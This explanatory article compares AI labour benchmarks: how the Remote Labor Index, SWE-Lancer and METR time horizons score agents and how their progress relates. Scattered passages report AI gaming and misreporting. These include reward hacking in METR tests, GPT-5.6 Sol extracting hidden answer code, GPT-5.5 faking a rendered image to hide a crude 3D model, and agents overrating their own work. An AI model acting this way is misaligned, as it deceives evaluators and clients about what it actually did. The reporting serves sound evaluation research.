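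Each project consists of a brief, any files needed for the work, and what the professional delivered. One brief is for a web game in which players merge falling objects into bigger ones. The game must work on phones and computers, be smaller than 5 megabytes, and have relaxing music and separate sounds for dropping and merging objects.

The prices are less reliable than SWE-Lancer's payouts. Freelancers reported them from their own past work, and some are estimates of a fair price for redoing the job rather than sums a client paid. About 5% of projects are missing a price, and 16% are missing a working time. Still, the logarithms of price and working time have a correlation of 0.785, so working time accounts for about 62% of the variation in log price.

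### Mostly visual and audio work

Only five of the index's 23 categories clearly involve software: web development, web and mobile design, game development, data analysis and data extraction. Most of the others are visual or audio work, such as animation, 3D modelling, architecture and music production.

The software projects in the index mainly produce things people can see, because evaluators inspect all work through a web page and the team left out work they couldn't easily judge that way. This ruled out back-end development (the servers and databases behind an app) and desktop programs. The team also dropped mobile apps and software testing, and none of the final categories covers running servers or networks.

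Mazeika and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks focused too much on software and writing, and that the index's mix of projects is closer to real freelance work. But their comparison with Upwork counts each of the site's categories once, however many jobs it contains, and they acknowledge that software makes up a larger share of the actual jobs. The index therefore fairly represents the variety of remote work but gives software less weight than clients do.

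The Remote Labor Index also excluded content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects. Including them would probably have raised the AIs' scores, so the index's success rate is not an estimate of how much freelance work AI could do.

### How people judge the work

Evaluators read the brief, look at the professional's work and the AI's, and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. If the professional's version has a small flaw, they allow the AI a similar one. Three people judge each project and the majority decides. Each evaluator has up to 20 minutes. In 2025, when many failures were obvious, they took 11.4 minutes on average.

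The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of reliability because nearly every project failed. Two people who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. The team's own checks are more informative. It reviewed every project that evaluators had accepted, and two researchers re-examined 50 randomly chosen projects and found none wrongly rejected. That result is still consistent with a wrongful rejection rate of up to 5.8%, which would raise the score of the best agent of October 2025 from 2.5% to about 8%.

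The standard is also stricter than it sounds, because freelancers chose which past jobs to offer and the team kept only those where the professional had succeeded. A second freelancer given the same brief might not match that work either. In Zhou and colleagues' office benchmark, even the best human submission earned less than half of the marks. The Remote Labor Index has no comparable human score.

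The team published only ten of the projects to stop AI companies from training on the rest, so most of the judgements are hard for outsiders to check. Epoch AI grades benchmarks as verified, flawed or lacking enough information for a verdict (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Its entry on the Remote Labor Index puts the benchmark in the last group.

### From automation rate to autoflation

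The main score is the automation rate, the share of projects where evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. A second score, dollars earned, is the sum of the original prices of those projects. Dividing it by $143,991 gives the earn rate.

AIs failed nearly every project, so these scores could hardly show progress in 2025. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also had evaluators compare AIs' work directly and calculated Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. The professionals are rated 1,000, and a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of producing the better work. The highest-rated AI in October 2025 was Manus, a commercial agent, with 509.

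The last measure, autoflation, is the percentage fall in the cost of the whole set of projects when each is done by the cheapest successful method, human or AI. Write *Hᵢ* for the professional's price for project *i*, and *Aᵢⱼ* for what it costs to have AI *j* do it. If the AI fails, *Aᵢⱼ* is infinite. Then

$$\text{autoflation} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \min\left(H_i,\ \min_j A_{ij}\right)}{\sum_i H_i}$$

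Suppose there are three projects and two AIs, with these invented costs:

| Project | Professional | First AI | Second AI | Cheapest success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logo | $100 | $3 | $10 | $3 |
| Data dashboard | $400 | failed | $20 | $20 |
| 3D animation | $1,500 | failed | failed | $1,500 |
| Total | $2,000 | | | $1,523 |

Autoflation is 1 − 1,523/2,000, or about 24%. The second AI completes two of the three projects, so its automation rate is 67%, but its earn rate is 25% because it fails the expensive animation.

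Autoflation describes all the tested AIs together, so adding another AI can raise it but never lower it. It is very sensitive to mistakes in judging work on expensive projects. Wrongly accepting an AI's cheap attempt at the $22,500 project would add almost 16 points. The formula also leaves out the cost of failed AI attempts, which a client would have to pay before hiring a human.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, one of the two public leaderboards, describes a different measure called cost savings, which averages the percentage saved on each project. The second AI saves 90% on the logo, 95% on the dashboard and nothing on the animation, for an average of 62%. Autoflation calculated for that AI alone would be 23.5%. The two figures differ only because the cost savings measure gives a $100 logo the same weight as a $1,500 animation.

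### The October 2025 scores by count and by money

Mazeika and colleagues published automation rates and earnings for the first agents they tested. The project counts and average prices below are calculated from those figures.

| Agent | Projects completed | Automation rate | Earned | Earn rate | Average price of completed projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | $1,720 | 1.2% | $287 |
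| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1% | $1,280 | 0.9% | $256 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% | $858 | 0.6% | $172 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1.7% | $1,180 | 0.8% | $295 |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | 1.3% | $520 | 0.4% | $173 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.8% | $210 | 0.15% | $105 |

Models rank differently by dollars earned than by projects completed. Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 completed the same number of projects, but Sonnet earned about 50% more. GPT-5 completed one project fewer than Grok 4 but earned more.

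Every agent's earn rate was less than half its automation rate, so the projects they completed were cheaper than average. Three of the six agents still completed projects that averaged more than the index's median price of $200, so they weren't limited to tiny jobs. The agents missed the few very expensive projects that make up much of the index's total value.

With so few successes, an agent could easily miss the expensive projects by chance. Prices in the index are roughly log-normal (their logarithms follow a bell curve), with a median of $200 and a mean of $633. Six projects picked at random would therefore total less than Manus's $1,720 about 30% of the time. All six agents fell short in the same way, which is somewhat stronger evidence, but several of them may have completed the same projects.

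If Manus had also completed the $22,500 project, its automation rate would have risen from 2.5% to 2.9% and its earn rate from 1.2% to 16.8%, putting the earn rate above the automation rate. By Kish's formula, the index has an effective number of tasks of at most about 36 when weighted by price, even if every project except the most expensive one cost the same.

Autoflation in October 2025 was about 4%, according to Neurohive's summary of the paper. That is close to the maximum possible, because the tested agents' combined earnings were less than 5% of the projects' total value. If the figure is right, different agents mostly succeeded on different projects.

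### Why the early scores were low

Scale AI concluded that the first results didn't support fears of imminent, widespread automation. It thought agents were good at creating things from scratch but poor at complex editing and following detailed instructions. One agent, asked to change the diamond in a client's ring, ignored the picture of the ring and submitted images of two new rings that didn't match each other. The few successes were mostly sound effects, logos, advertisements, reports and data visualisations.

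Of the failed submissions, 46% were of unprofessional quality, 36% were incomplete, and 18% had corrupt, empty or unusable files. A submission could have more than one of these faults. One incomplete submission was an 8-second video for a brief that called for 8 minutes. An agent with more time, better tools or an instruction to check its work might have avoided some of the simpler faults.

In the first tests of the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues allowed up to $30 of computing per project, but the average attempt cost only $2.34. Sessions in their computer-use environment, where the model controls a desktop with a mouse and keyboard, ended after an hour by default. The scaffold also affected the results. GPT-5 completed four projects when it worked through typed commands and two when it used the desktop.

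### The rise in 2026

By July 2026 the best automation rate was 15.8%, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The Center for AI Safety had changed the test conditions considerably, running Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex CLI, the companies' own coding agents, with an added tool for operating a desktop. The desktop had more than 30 professional programs for tasks such as 3D modelling and video editing. Agents could use a powerful graphics processor and had up to 24 hours per project.

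The Center also added a critic, a second agent that opened the finished files, took screenshots and compared the work with the brief as a demanding client might. The first agent then revised its work until the critic approved it or the money ran out. The Center found this especially useful because agents tended to overrate their own work.

The spending cap was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which cost more per token. The higher cap is three quarters of the median project's price. If every attempt had reached it, Fable 5 would have cost about $950 per success, more than the average project's price. The actual cost was lower because the Center chose caps that most attempts wouldn't reach, but failed attempts no longer cost the trivial sums they did in 2025.

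The rise came from both better models and better test conditions, and the published scores don't show how much each contributed. The previous leader, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 4.2% in a different scaffold, so comparing models within the July tests is fairer. In those tests, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% with the same scaffold and critic as Fable 5, so the new set-up can't explain the whole rise, although the larger budget may have helped Fable 5.

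Fable 5's first published score was 16.1%, as Clark (2026) reported in the AI newsletter *Import AI 464*. It covered only 218 of the 240 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the testers had finished, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The score corresponds to 35 successes, so it would have fallen to 14.6% if the model had failed all 22 missing projects. The Center said these projects were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty, according to 新智元's Chinese news report *AI打工大排行* (2026). The later score of 15.8% matches 38 successes out of 240, which would mean that Fable 5 completed three of the last 22.

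Newer models have done much better. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that it completed 41.3% of the projects in the company's launch comparison, about twice as many as Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

| Reported | Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
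| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Scale Labs gives no error bars for these rates. Treating the projects as a random sample gives 95% intervals of about ±5 points for Fable 5 and ±6 points for Fable 5.2. The gap between those two models is far too large to be due to chance, but chance could easily explain the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

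### Missing dollar figures

Scale Labs still defined dollars earned as a measure in July 2026, but its leaderboard ranked models by automation rate alone. The Center's July update didn't include earnings either, so the October 2025 figures are still the latest published comparison of success by number of projects and by dollars earned.

Automation rates can't substitute for the missing earnings figures because project prices vary so much. If prices follow the log-normal curve described above, the cheapest 99 projects account for about 4% of the total pay and the most expensive 99 for about 90%. Fable 5.2's earn rate could be almost anywhere between those two figures.

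The model's earn rate is probably much closer to its automation rate than the early agents' earn rates were to theirs. With 99 successes, a model is less likely to miss all the expensive projects by chance, and in July the Center found that success rates didn't fall on longer projects, which usually cost more. The testers already have the prices, so they could settle this by publishing the total earned.

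New autoflation figures would be just as useful, because autoflation depends on the price of AI as well as its ability. A cheaper model can raise autoflation without completing more projects, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists lower prices than the previous version's.

### An AI judge that was too generous

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center tried replacing the evaluators with an AI agent. This judge opened both versions of a project in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The Center adjusted its strictness until it accepted about as many projects from four earlier models as people had, roughly 3%. It then tried the judge on two newer models:

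| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

The judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did but greatly exaggerated the improvement. According to the Center, judging a project properly requires operating professional software well, which is one of the things AI agents are worst at. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, and only someone who opened the actual 3D model would notice that it was crude and had no surface textures.

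The critic that helps agents revise their work presumably has the same weakness, so it may lead them to produce work that looks better than it is. For example, Fable 5's attempt at a ring with a different diamond was far better than earlier attempts, but up close its prongs were crude and rounded. The Center said no client would have accepted it.

Evaluators may also start to miss such faults. Mazeika and colleagues expected their evaluators to agree less as AI work became more complex, and suggested using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time. The 20-minute limit was enough to spot an empty file or a childish drawing, but it is short for finding a subtle mistake in a project that took a professional several days.

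### Software in the index

For software, the index's main advantage over SWE-Lancer is that agents have to build a whole product from a brief. An agent making the merging game has to design the screen, write the code, choose the sounds and package the files so the game runs. Patching Expensify's app requires much less of this.

A low score can therefore hide good programming. The typical failures listed by Mazeika and colleagues include web games that worked but had unprofessional graphics. A client would reject such a game, but the rejection is weak evidence of whether the AI can write code. Even in October 2025, agents did well at coding interactive data visualisations. Claude Sonnet 4 completed about two thirds of UpBench's simpler software jobs, while its successor Sonnet 4.5 managed only 2.1% of the Remote Labor Index.

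A high score doesn't prove good programming either. The published rates don't separate software from other work. If 24 of the 240 projects were software, Fable 5.2's 99 successes could include anywhere from none to all 24 of them. As with SWE-Lancer's tests, messy code would probably pass if the product worked as the client wanted. The scores provide no direct evidence about back-end work or about maintaining a large program over time.

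Separate automation rates and earnings for the web, game and data projects would make the index more useful for judging AI on software work, but they would be imprecise. With 50 such projects and an automation rate of 50%, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 36% to 64%, and the interval for earnings would be wider.

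## Whether dollar scores and time horizons show the same progress

Between February 2025 and February 2026, the best score OpenAI had published for SWE-Lancer's individual-contributor tasks roughly tripled, from 26.2% to 81.4%. Over almost the same year, METR's longest time horizon grew about twelvefold, from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the difference in growth comes from the units, because a percentage can't exceed 100. But the units don't explain why SWE-Lancer scores jumped in late 2025, when METR's horizons for OpenAI's models barely moved.

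### The SWE-Lancer scores after February 2025

OpenAI has reported some of the later scores in dollars and others as percentages. *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) lists the money that eight models earned on the individual-contributor tasks in SWE-Lancer Diamond, but not the total available. That total was about $236,000 in the first results, and the approximate shares below are calculated from it. *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) and *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) list only percentages.

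| Published | Model | Score | Unit | Reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.2% | tasks | – |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 20% | tasks | – |
| April 2025 | o4-mini | $56,375 (about 24%) | dollars | – |
| August 2025 | o4-mini | $66,000 (about 28%) | dollars | high |
| August 2025 | o3 | $86,000 (about 36%) | dollars | high |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | $112,000 (about 47%) | dollars | high |
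| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex | 66.3% | not stated | high |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 79.9% | not stated | extra high |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 74.6% | not stated | extra high |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2-Codex | 76.0% | not stated | extra high |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 81.4% | not stated | extra high |

Reasoning effort is a setting for how long the model thinks before it acts. The top scores come from the extra-high level, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. This level is slower and more expensive than medium, which OpenAI still recommended for most everyday work.

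The rise is too large to come only from changes in how scores were reported. Even GPT-5 nano, the smallest and cheapest of the GPT-5 models, earned $49,000 in August 2025, more than the $41,625 that GPT-4.5 earned six months earlier. But the scores don't form a consistent series. The same model, o4-mini, appears twice in the table, and its earnings rose 17% between April and August. OpenAI revised the tasks in July so that they no longer needed an internet connection, which may explain some of that increase.

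The percentages from November onwards are also hard to interpret. The current Diamond set has 198 individual-contributor tasks, and none of the five percentages matches a whole number of passes out of 198. For example, 150 passes would be 75.8% and 151 would be 76.3%, but GPT-5.2-Codex scored 76.0%. The scores could be averages over several attempts, shares of the total pay, or results on a slightly different set of tasks. Earlier models scored about the same by tasks as by dollars, so it may not matter much which one the percentages measure, though one very expensive job could still make the two differ.

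With around 200 tasks, a score near 80% has a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus 5 or 6 points. The table therefore can't establish that GPT-5.3-Codex is better at these tasks than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, or that the two GPT-5.2 models are worse.

OpenAI still reported SWE-Lancer in February 2026, but only in the last row of an appendix to a launch announcement that highlighted four other benchmarks. By then, OpenAI's launch figures no longer included the dollar amounts that had made SWE-Lancer well known.

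### Why one curve flattens and the other keeps rising

A share cannot exceed 100%, while a time horizon can keep doubling as long as there are longer tasks to measure it with. An AI whose time horizon doubles at a steady rate will therefore seem to slow down when its score is a percentage. The table shows what would happen to a model that starts at 26.2%, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, if each doubling of its horizon raised its log-odds of success by 0.6, the average slope in METR's suite.

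| Doublings of the horizon | Score | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | – |
| 1 | 39% | 13 points |
| 2 | 54% | 15 points |
| 3 | 68% | 14 points |
| 4 | 80% | 11 points |
| 5 | 88% | 8 points |
| 6 | 93% | 5 points |
| 7 | 96% | 3 points |

The seventh doubling adds only 3 points, although it counts as much as the second when progress is measured by time horizon. On a benchmark with 200 tasks, a gain that small would be indistinguishable from noise. The best score on the Remote Labor Index was 41.3% in November 2026, so a doubling would still raise it noticeably.

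Progress on METR's own tasks looks much smaller when measured by percentage score than by time horizon. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* noted that o3 scored 66% on the suite, GPT-5 scored 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75%. Opus 4.5's time horizon, however, was about twice GPT-5's and three times o3's. The commenter said sceptics could use the percentages to argue that a year of enormous investment had bought very little.

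A METR employee explained in reply that the tasks are spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of the time they take humans, and that models' scores on them have risen at a roughly steady rate. METR's tasks range from one second to more than 20 hours, which is about 16 doublings. If the tasks were spread perfectly evenly, each doubling of the horizon would bring about one sixteenth of the suite, or 6%, within reach. From o3 to Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 1.6 times, which should have raised the score by about 10 points, and the score rose by 9.

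SWE-Lancer's tasks probably vary much less in size than METR's, so a model can go from failing most of them to passing most of them in fewer doublings. In the table above, each doubling in the middle of the range adds 13 to 15 points, more than twice as much as in METR's suite. SWE-Lancer is therefore more sensitive to progress for about a year, but nearly useless for measuring it after that. METR's suite stays useful for longer because its tasks cover a wide range of lengths, but it has fewer tasks in each part of that range.

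Faulty tasks are a bigger problem when percentage scores are high. If 5% of SWE-Lancer's tasks were impossible because of a broken test, GPT-5.3-Codex would have passed 86% of the possible ones. By the conversion explained below, that correction would add half a doubling to its time horizon, but the same correction would add only a tenth of a doubling to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

### Converting a score into a horizon

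METR's curve gives a way to put both measures on one scale. Suppose two models attempt the same tasks, with scores *p₁* and *p₂* and horizons *h₁* and *h₂*. If the tasks are all about the same length, that length cancels out:

$$\log_2\frac{h_2}{h_1} = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2} - \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}\right)$$

The left side is the number of times the horizon has doubled. When the score rises from 26.2% to 81.4%, its log-odds rise by 2.51, from −1.04 to 1.48. Dividing 2.51 by METR's usual slope of 0.6 gives 4.2 doublings, or an 18-fold increase in the horizon.

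METR's time horizons show growth of a similar size. In its January 2026 figures, the longest horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 about nine months later. That is 2.4 doublings, or a rate of 3.2 a year. METR's fitted trend implies 4.1 doublings a year for models released since 2024 and 2.8 for models released since 2023.

The comparison is inexact because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already several months old when OpenAI published its score. The model came out in June 2024, with a new version in October. Counting from either release date instead gives between 2.6 and 3.2 doublings a year on SWE-Lancer, which is still within or close to the range of METR's trends.

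This agreement would be more impressive if the slope had come from SWE-Lancer, where the rough estimate is only 0.1 to 0.2 per doubling of price. The lower the slope, the more growth the formula produces from the same scores:

| Assumed slope | Doublings | Growth in the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4.2 | 18 times |
| 0.25 | 10 | about 1,000 times |
| 0.15 | 17 | about 110,000 times |

With a slope of 0.15 and a typical price of $500, the task-value horizon would have risen from $4 to about $460,000. SWE-Lancer's results don't support the claim that AI can do half of all software jobs worth $460,000, so the scores can't be converted into a horizon in dollars.

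A horizon in hours might still work, since noise in prices can hide a steeper fall in success with hours. But without human times for SWE-Lancer's tasks, the slope of 0.6 is an assumption taken from a different set of tasks. *How to game the METR plot* reproduced METR's exponential trend from overall accuracy alone by assuming a constant slope of 0.7. That worked because METR knows how long its tasks are and because success on them falls with length.

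The estimate also depends on how much the tasks vary in length. If the human times of SWE-Lancer's tasks typically differed from the average by a factor of four, the same rise in score would correspond to about 5.2 doublings of the time horizon instead of 4.2, because the score on a mix of easy and hard tasks rises less with each doubling.

Equal numbers of doublings may not represent equal progress either. A comparison that starts with an early model will include some doublings that required little improvement, because they fall in the nearly flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes.

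### Models with scores on both tests

OpenAI and METR have both tested some of the same models, which allows a check that relies less on the assumed slope. For each model, the last column of the next table estimates how long SWE-Lancer's tasks would have to take a person for the model's score to fit its METR horizon, with a slope of 0.6. GPT-5's share of about 47%, for instance, is slightly below half, so the tasks would have to take slightly longer than its horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. If the two tests measured the same progress, the estimates would be about the same for every model.

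| Model | SWE-Lancer | METR horizon (95% interval) | Implied task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 9 min (4 to 18 min) | 2 h 35 min |
| o3 | about 36% | 1 h 34 min (48 min to 2 h 45 min) | 3 h |
| GPT-5 | about 47% | 2 h 17 min (1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min) | 2 h 34 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 79.9% | 2 h 42 min (1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min) | 33 min |

(All four horizons come from METR's original suite.)

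For the first three models, dollar scores and time horizons agree surprisingly well. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the time horizon doubled 3.9 times and the log-odds on SWE-Lancer rose by 2.3, or about 0.6 per doubling. This gives some support for using METR's slope to compare models on SWE-Lancer, though three models are very little evidence and the intervals are wide.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max doesn't fit, because its SWE-Lancer score implies a horizon about five and a half times GPT-5's, or more than 12 hours, while METR measured an increase of less than 20%. The width of METR's intervals doesn't explain the gap, since even the top of the model's interval is under 6 hours. METR also notes that errors in its horizons are highly correlated between models, because much of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the suite. Comparisons between two models are therefore more reliable than their separate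 intervals suggest.

The missing dollar total could make the break look sharper than it was. If OpenAI's revisions reduced the money available to $170,000, GPT-5 earned 66% of it, the same share as GPT-5.1-Codex in November. The implied lengths would then fall steadily, from 2 hours 35 minutes for GPT-4o to 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, about an hour for GPT-5 and half an hour for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and SWE-Lancer scores would have risen faster than METR's horizons throughout. The total doesn't affect the comparison between the first and last models, because OpenAI published their scores as percentages. Between those two models, the log-odds rose by about 0.9 for every doubling of the horizon.

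OpenAI's other results from the same announcements suggest that the extra gain was specific to SWE-Lancer. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests bug fixes in open-source projects, GPT-5 scored 74.9% and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 77.9%. At a slope of 0.6, that converts to a horizon 1.2 times as long, in line with METR's measurement. (GPT-5's score leaves out 23 of the 500 problems. Counting them all as failures would raise the factor to about 1.5.)

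The November announcement also allows a comparison in which the models and effort settings are the same throughout. From GPT-5.1-Codex at high effort to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at extra high, the scores changed as follows:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1-Codex | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | 66.3% | 79.9% | 0.70 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.7% | 77.9% | 0.23 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 52.8% | 58.1% | 0.21 |

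Scores on SWE-Lancer improved about three times as much as the others. Longer reasoning is a plausible explanation. In the first SWE-Lancer results, letting o1 think for longer raised its score by 0.66 in log-odds, nearly as much as the difference between the two Codex models. Extra computation seems to help less on METR's tasks, at least when the budget of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) is already large. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only a modest benefit beyond 5 million.

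Training may also have helped, because OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on writing pull requests and on front-end coding, which produces the part of software that users see. SWE-Lancer consists largely of such work, while METR's suite also covers machine learning and cybersecurity. If so, the model really did get better at fixing apps like Expensify's, but that wouldn't mean it could handle much longer software tasks in general.

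The scaffold might also explain some of the difference. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have a horizon of less than an hour in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own. However, METR couldn't run the two scaffolds on exactly the same tasks. It suspects that Codex suits a different style of work than METR's tasks require. Similarly, OpenAI's scaffold could suit SWE-Lancer better than METR's would.

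The late-2025 jump therefore probably came from a mixture of longer reasoning, training on similar work and changes to the test. It's weak evidence that AI can do software tasks five times as long as before.

### Too few long tasks

METR's time horizon estimates have become less reliable as the horizons have grown. In November 2025, METR estimated the limits of its original task suite using a hypothetical agent that matched the best real agent's result on each task. This composite agent had a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without seven tasks that METR had identified as problematic. Both figures are too high because choosing the best result on each task favors lucky results. On this suite, an AI that could do everything any tested agent had managed would still have been hard to distinguish from a much better one.

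The January 2026 suite, with 31 tasks of eight hours or more, lowered the top of the interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But the lengths of most of those tasks were only estimated, and no task in the suite was longer than 30 hours. A model with a 12-hour horizon has few longer tasks to fail, so the curve depends heavily on how it does on shorter ones.

The task lengths are also uncertain. METR calculated that 80% of individual human timings are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. Errors of this size tend to exaggerate the longest horizons. The tasks listed as longest are there partly because someone overestimated their length, so an AI that passes them gets credit for more hours than it should. One rough correction lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38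 minutes. METR considers the size of this effect very uncertain and can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60% for leading models.

Cheating makes time horizons increasingly difficult to measure. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it reviewed 27 suspicious attempts out of 385 and judged 14 to be reward hacking. Counting those 14 as failures lowered the model's horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June 2026, cheated more often than any other public model tested in the same scaffold, and that its horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

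SWE-Lancer has similar problems, but outsiders know less about them. OpenAI chooses the scaffold, effort level and tasks, runs its own models and publishes a single score without an error bar. It doesn't report how many attempts it rejected for cheating. Later models may have been trained on the answers. METR isn't completely independent either, since OpenAI had to approve its GPT-5.6 Sol summary before publication. But METR publishes intervals, the data behind its curves and estimates of how much the result changes under other assumptions, so readers can see why its 12-hour estimate might really be 7 hours. They can't check SWE-Lancer's 81.4% score in the same way.

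The weaknesses in METR's measure mostly affect the level of the time horizon, not its growth. In ErnestScribbler's robustness check, accounting for uncertainty about human times widened the intervals for individual horizons by 14% but hardly changed the doubling times. Removing the seven problematic tasks from the original suite lengthened the horizons of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by the same 28%, so the ratio between them stayed the same. SWE-Lancer's level is easy to understand, because a score of 80% means roughly four fifths of the tasks or the money, but changes in effort, task set and unit make its growth unreliable.

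### Progress since late 2025

The top SWE-Lancer score rose by only 1.5 points between November 2025 and February 2026. METR's longest horizon more than doubled over the same period, from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. At a slope of 0.6, a doubling would take a model from 79.9% to about 88%, so the ceiling alone doesn't explain such a small gain. However, the two series follow different companies' models, and sampling error could hide a gain of several points. Comparing GPT-5.3-Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI ran at the same effort, gives a clearer picture:

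| Benchmark | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | Doublings at a slope of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 56.4% | 56.8% | 0.03 |
| SWE-Lancer | 76.0% | 81.4% | 0.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 64.0% | 77.3% | 1.1 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 38.2% | 64.7% | 1.8 |

SWE-Bench Pro has harder bug-fixing tasks in four programming languages, and OSWorld-Verified has tasks on a computer's desktop. The same change of model produces almost no gain on one benchmark and nearly two doublings on another. Some of this difference must come from the conversion, since the four benchmarks are unlikely to share one slope, but the model clearly improved much more at some kinds of work than at others. The gain on SWE-Lancer falls in the middle, with no sign that progress on it had stopped.

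Time horizons are much more useful than dollar scores for following progress beyond this point. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. The November figure of about a working week is close to 40 hours, although it comes from a newer suite with different tasks. For a model that starts at 81.4% on SWE-Lancer, growth in its horizon from 12 to 40 hours would add only about 11 points to its score. A forecaster could hardly tell a fast year from a very fast one using SWE-Lancer scores, particularly if some of the remaining tasks are faulty.

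Both measures also mainly cover work that a computer can check, so agreement between them is evidence mainly about that kind of work. METR's November update added tasks that need more judgement, and the results were much worse. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. SWE-Lancer's management tasks are its closest match to tasks that need judgement, but OpenAI's later scores leave them out.

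## From benchmark earnings to automated software labour

Passing 81% of SWE-Lancer's programming tasks does not by itself show that an AI could take over about 81% of paid programming, but benchmark scores do appear in arguments about AI replacing workers. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026) pairs a rise in the best Remote Labor Index score, from 2.5% to 15.8% in eight months, with more than 100,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. The Center acknowledges that its dashboard leaves out new jobs, productivity gains and people who find other work.

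Getting from a share of payouts to a share of labour takes four premises:

- The benchmark's jobs resemble the rest of paid software work.
- Clients would accept work that passes the tests.
- The AI costs less than a person, even after counting failed attempts and the time people spend specifying and checking.
- Prices and the amount of work stay the same once AI can do the jobs.

Anyone who uses a time horizon to forecast automation relies on some of these premises too.

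### Freelance jobs and the rest of software work

A freelance job has to make sense to an outsider. That makes it hard to put some of an employed engineer's work into a job post, such as helping decide what to build, finding out why an old system works the way it does, and changing plans when a customer or colleague wants something else.

Brand and Burnham compared the Remote Labor Index with two other benchmarks of economically valuable work. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, has tasks in banking, consulting and law. GDPval, from OpenAI, covers 44 occupations.

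| | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the tasks | Past freelance projects | Experts invented them | Experts invented them |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 2 hours | 7 hours |
| Information supplied | Only what the task needs | Many irrelevant files as well | Only what the task needs |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 30% | 74% |

In all three benchmarks, the AI gets one fixed set of instructions and submits one result. Nobody answers questions or changes the requirements. APEX-Agents is messier than the other two because the AI has to search through duplicate files and half-finished projects. But its builders also adjusted the tasks to make them harder for models, which may have made them less typical of real work.

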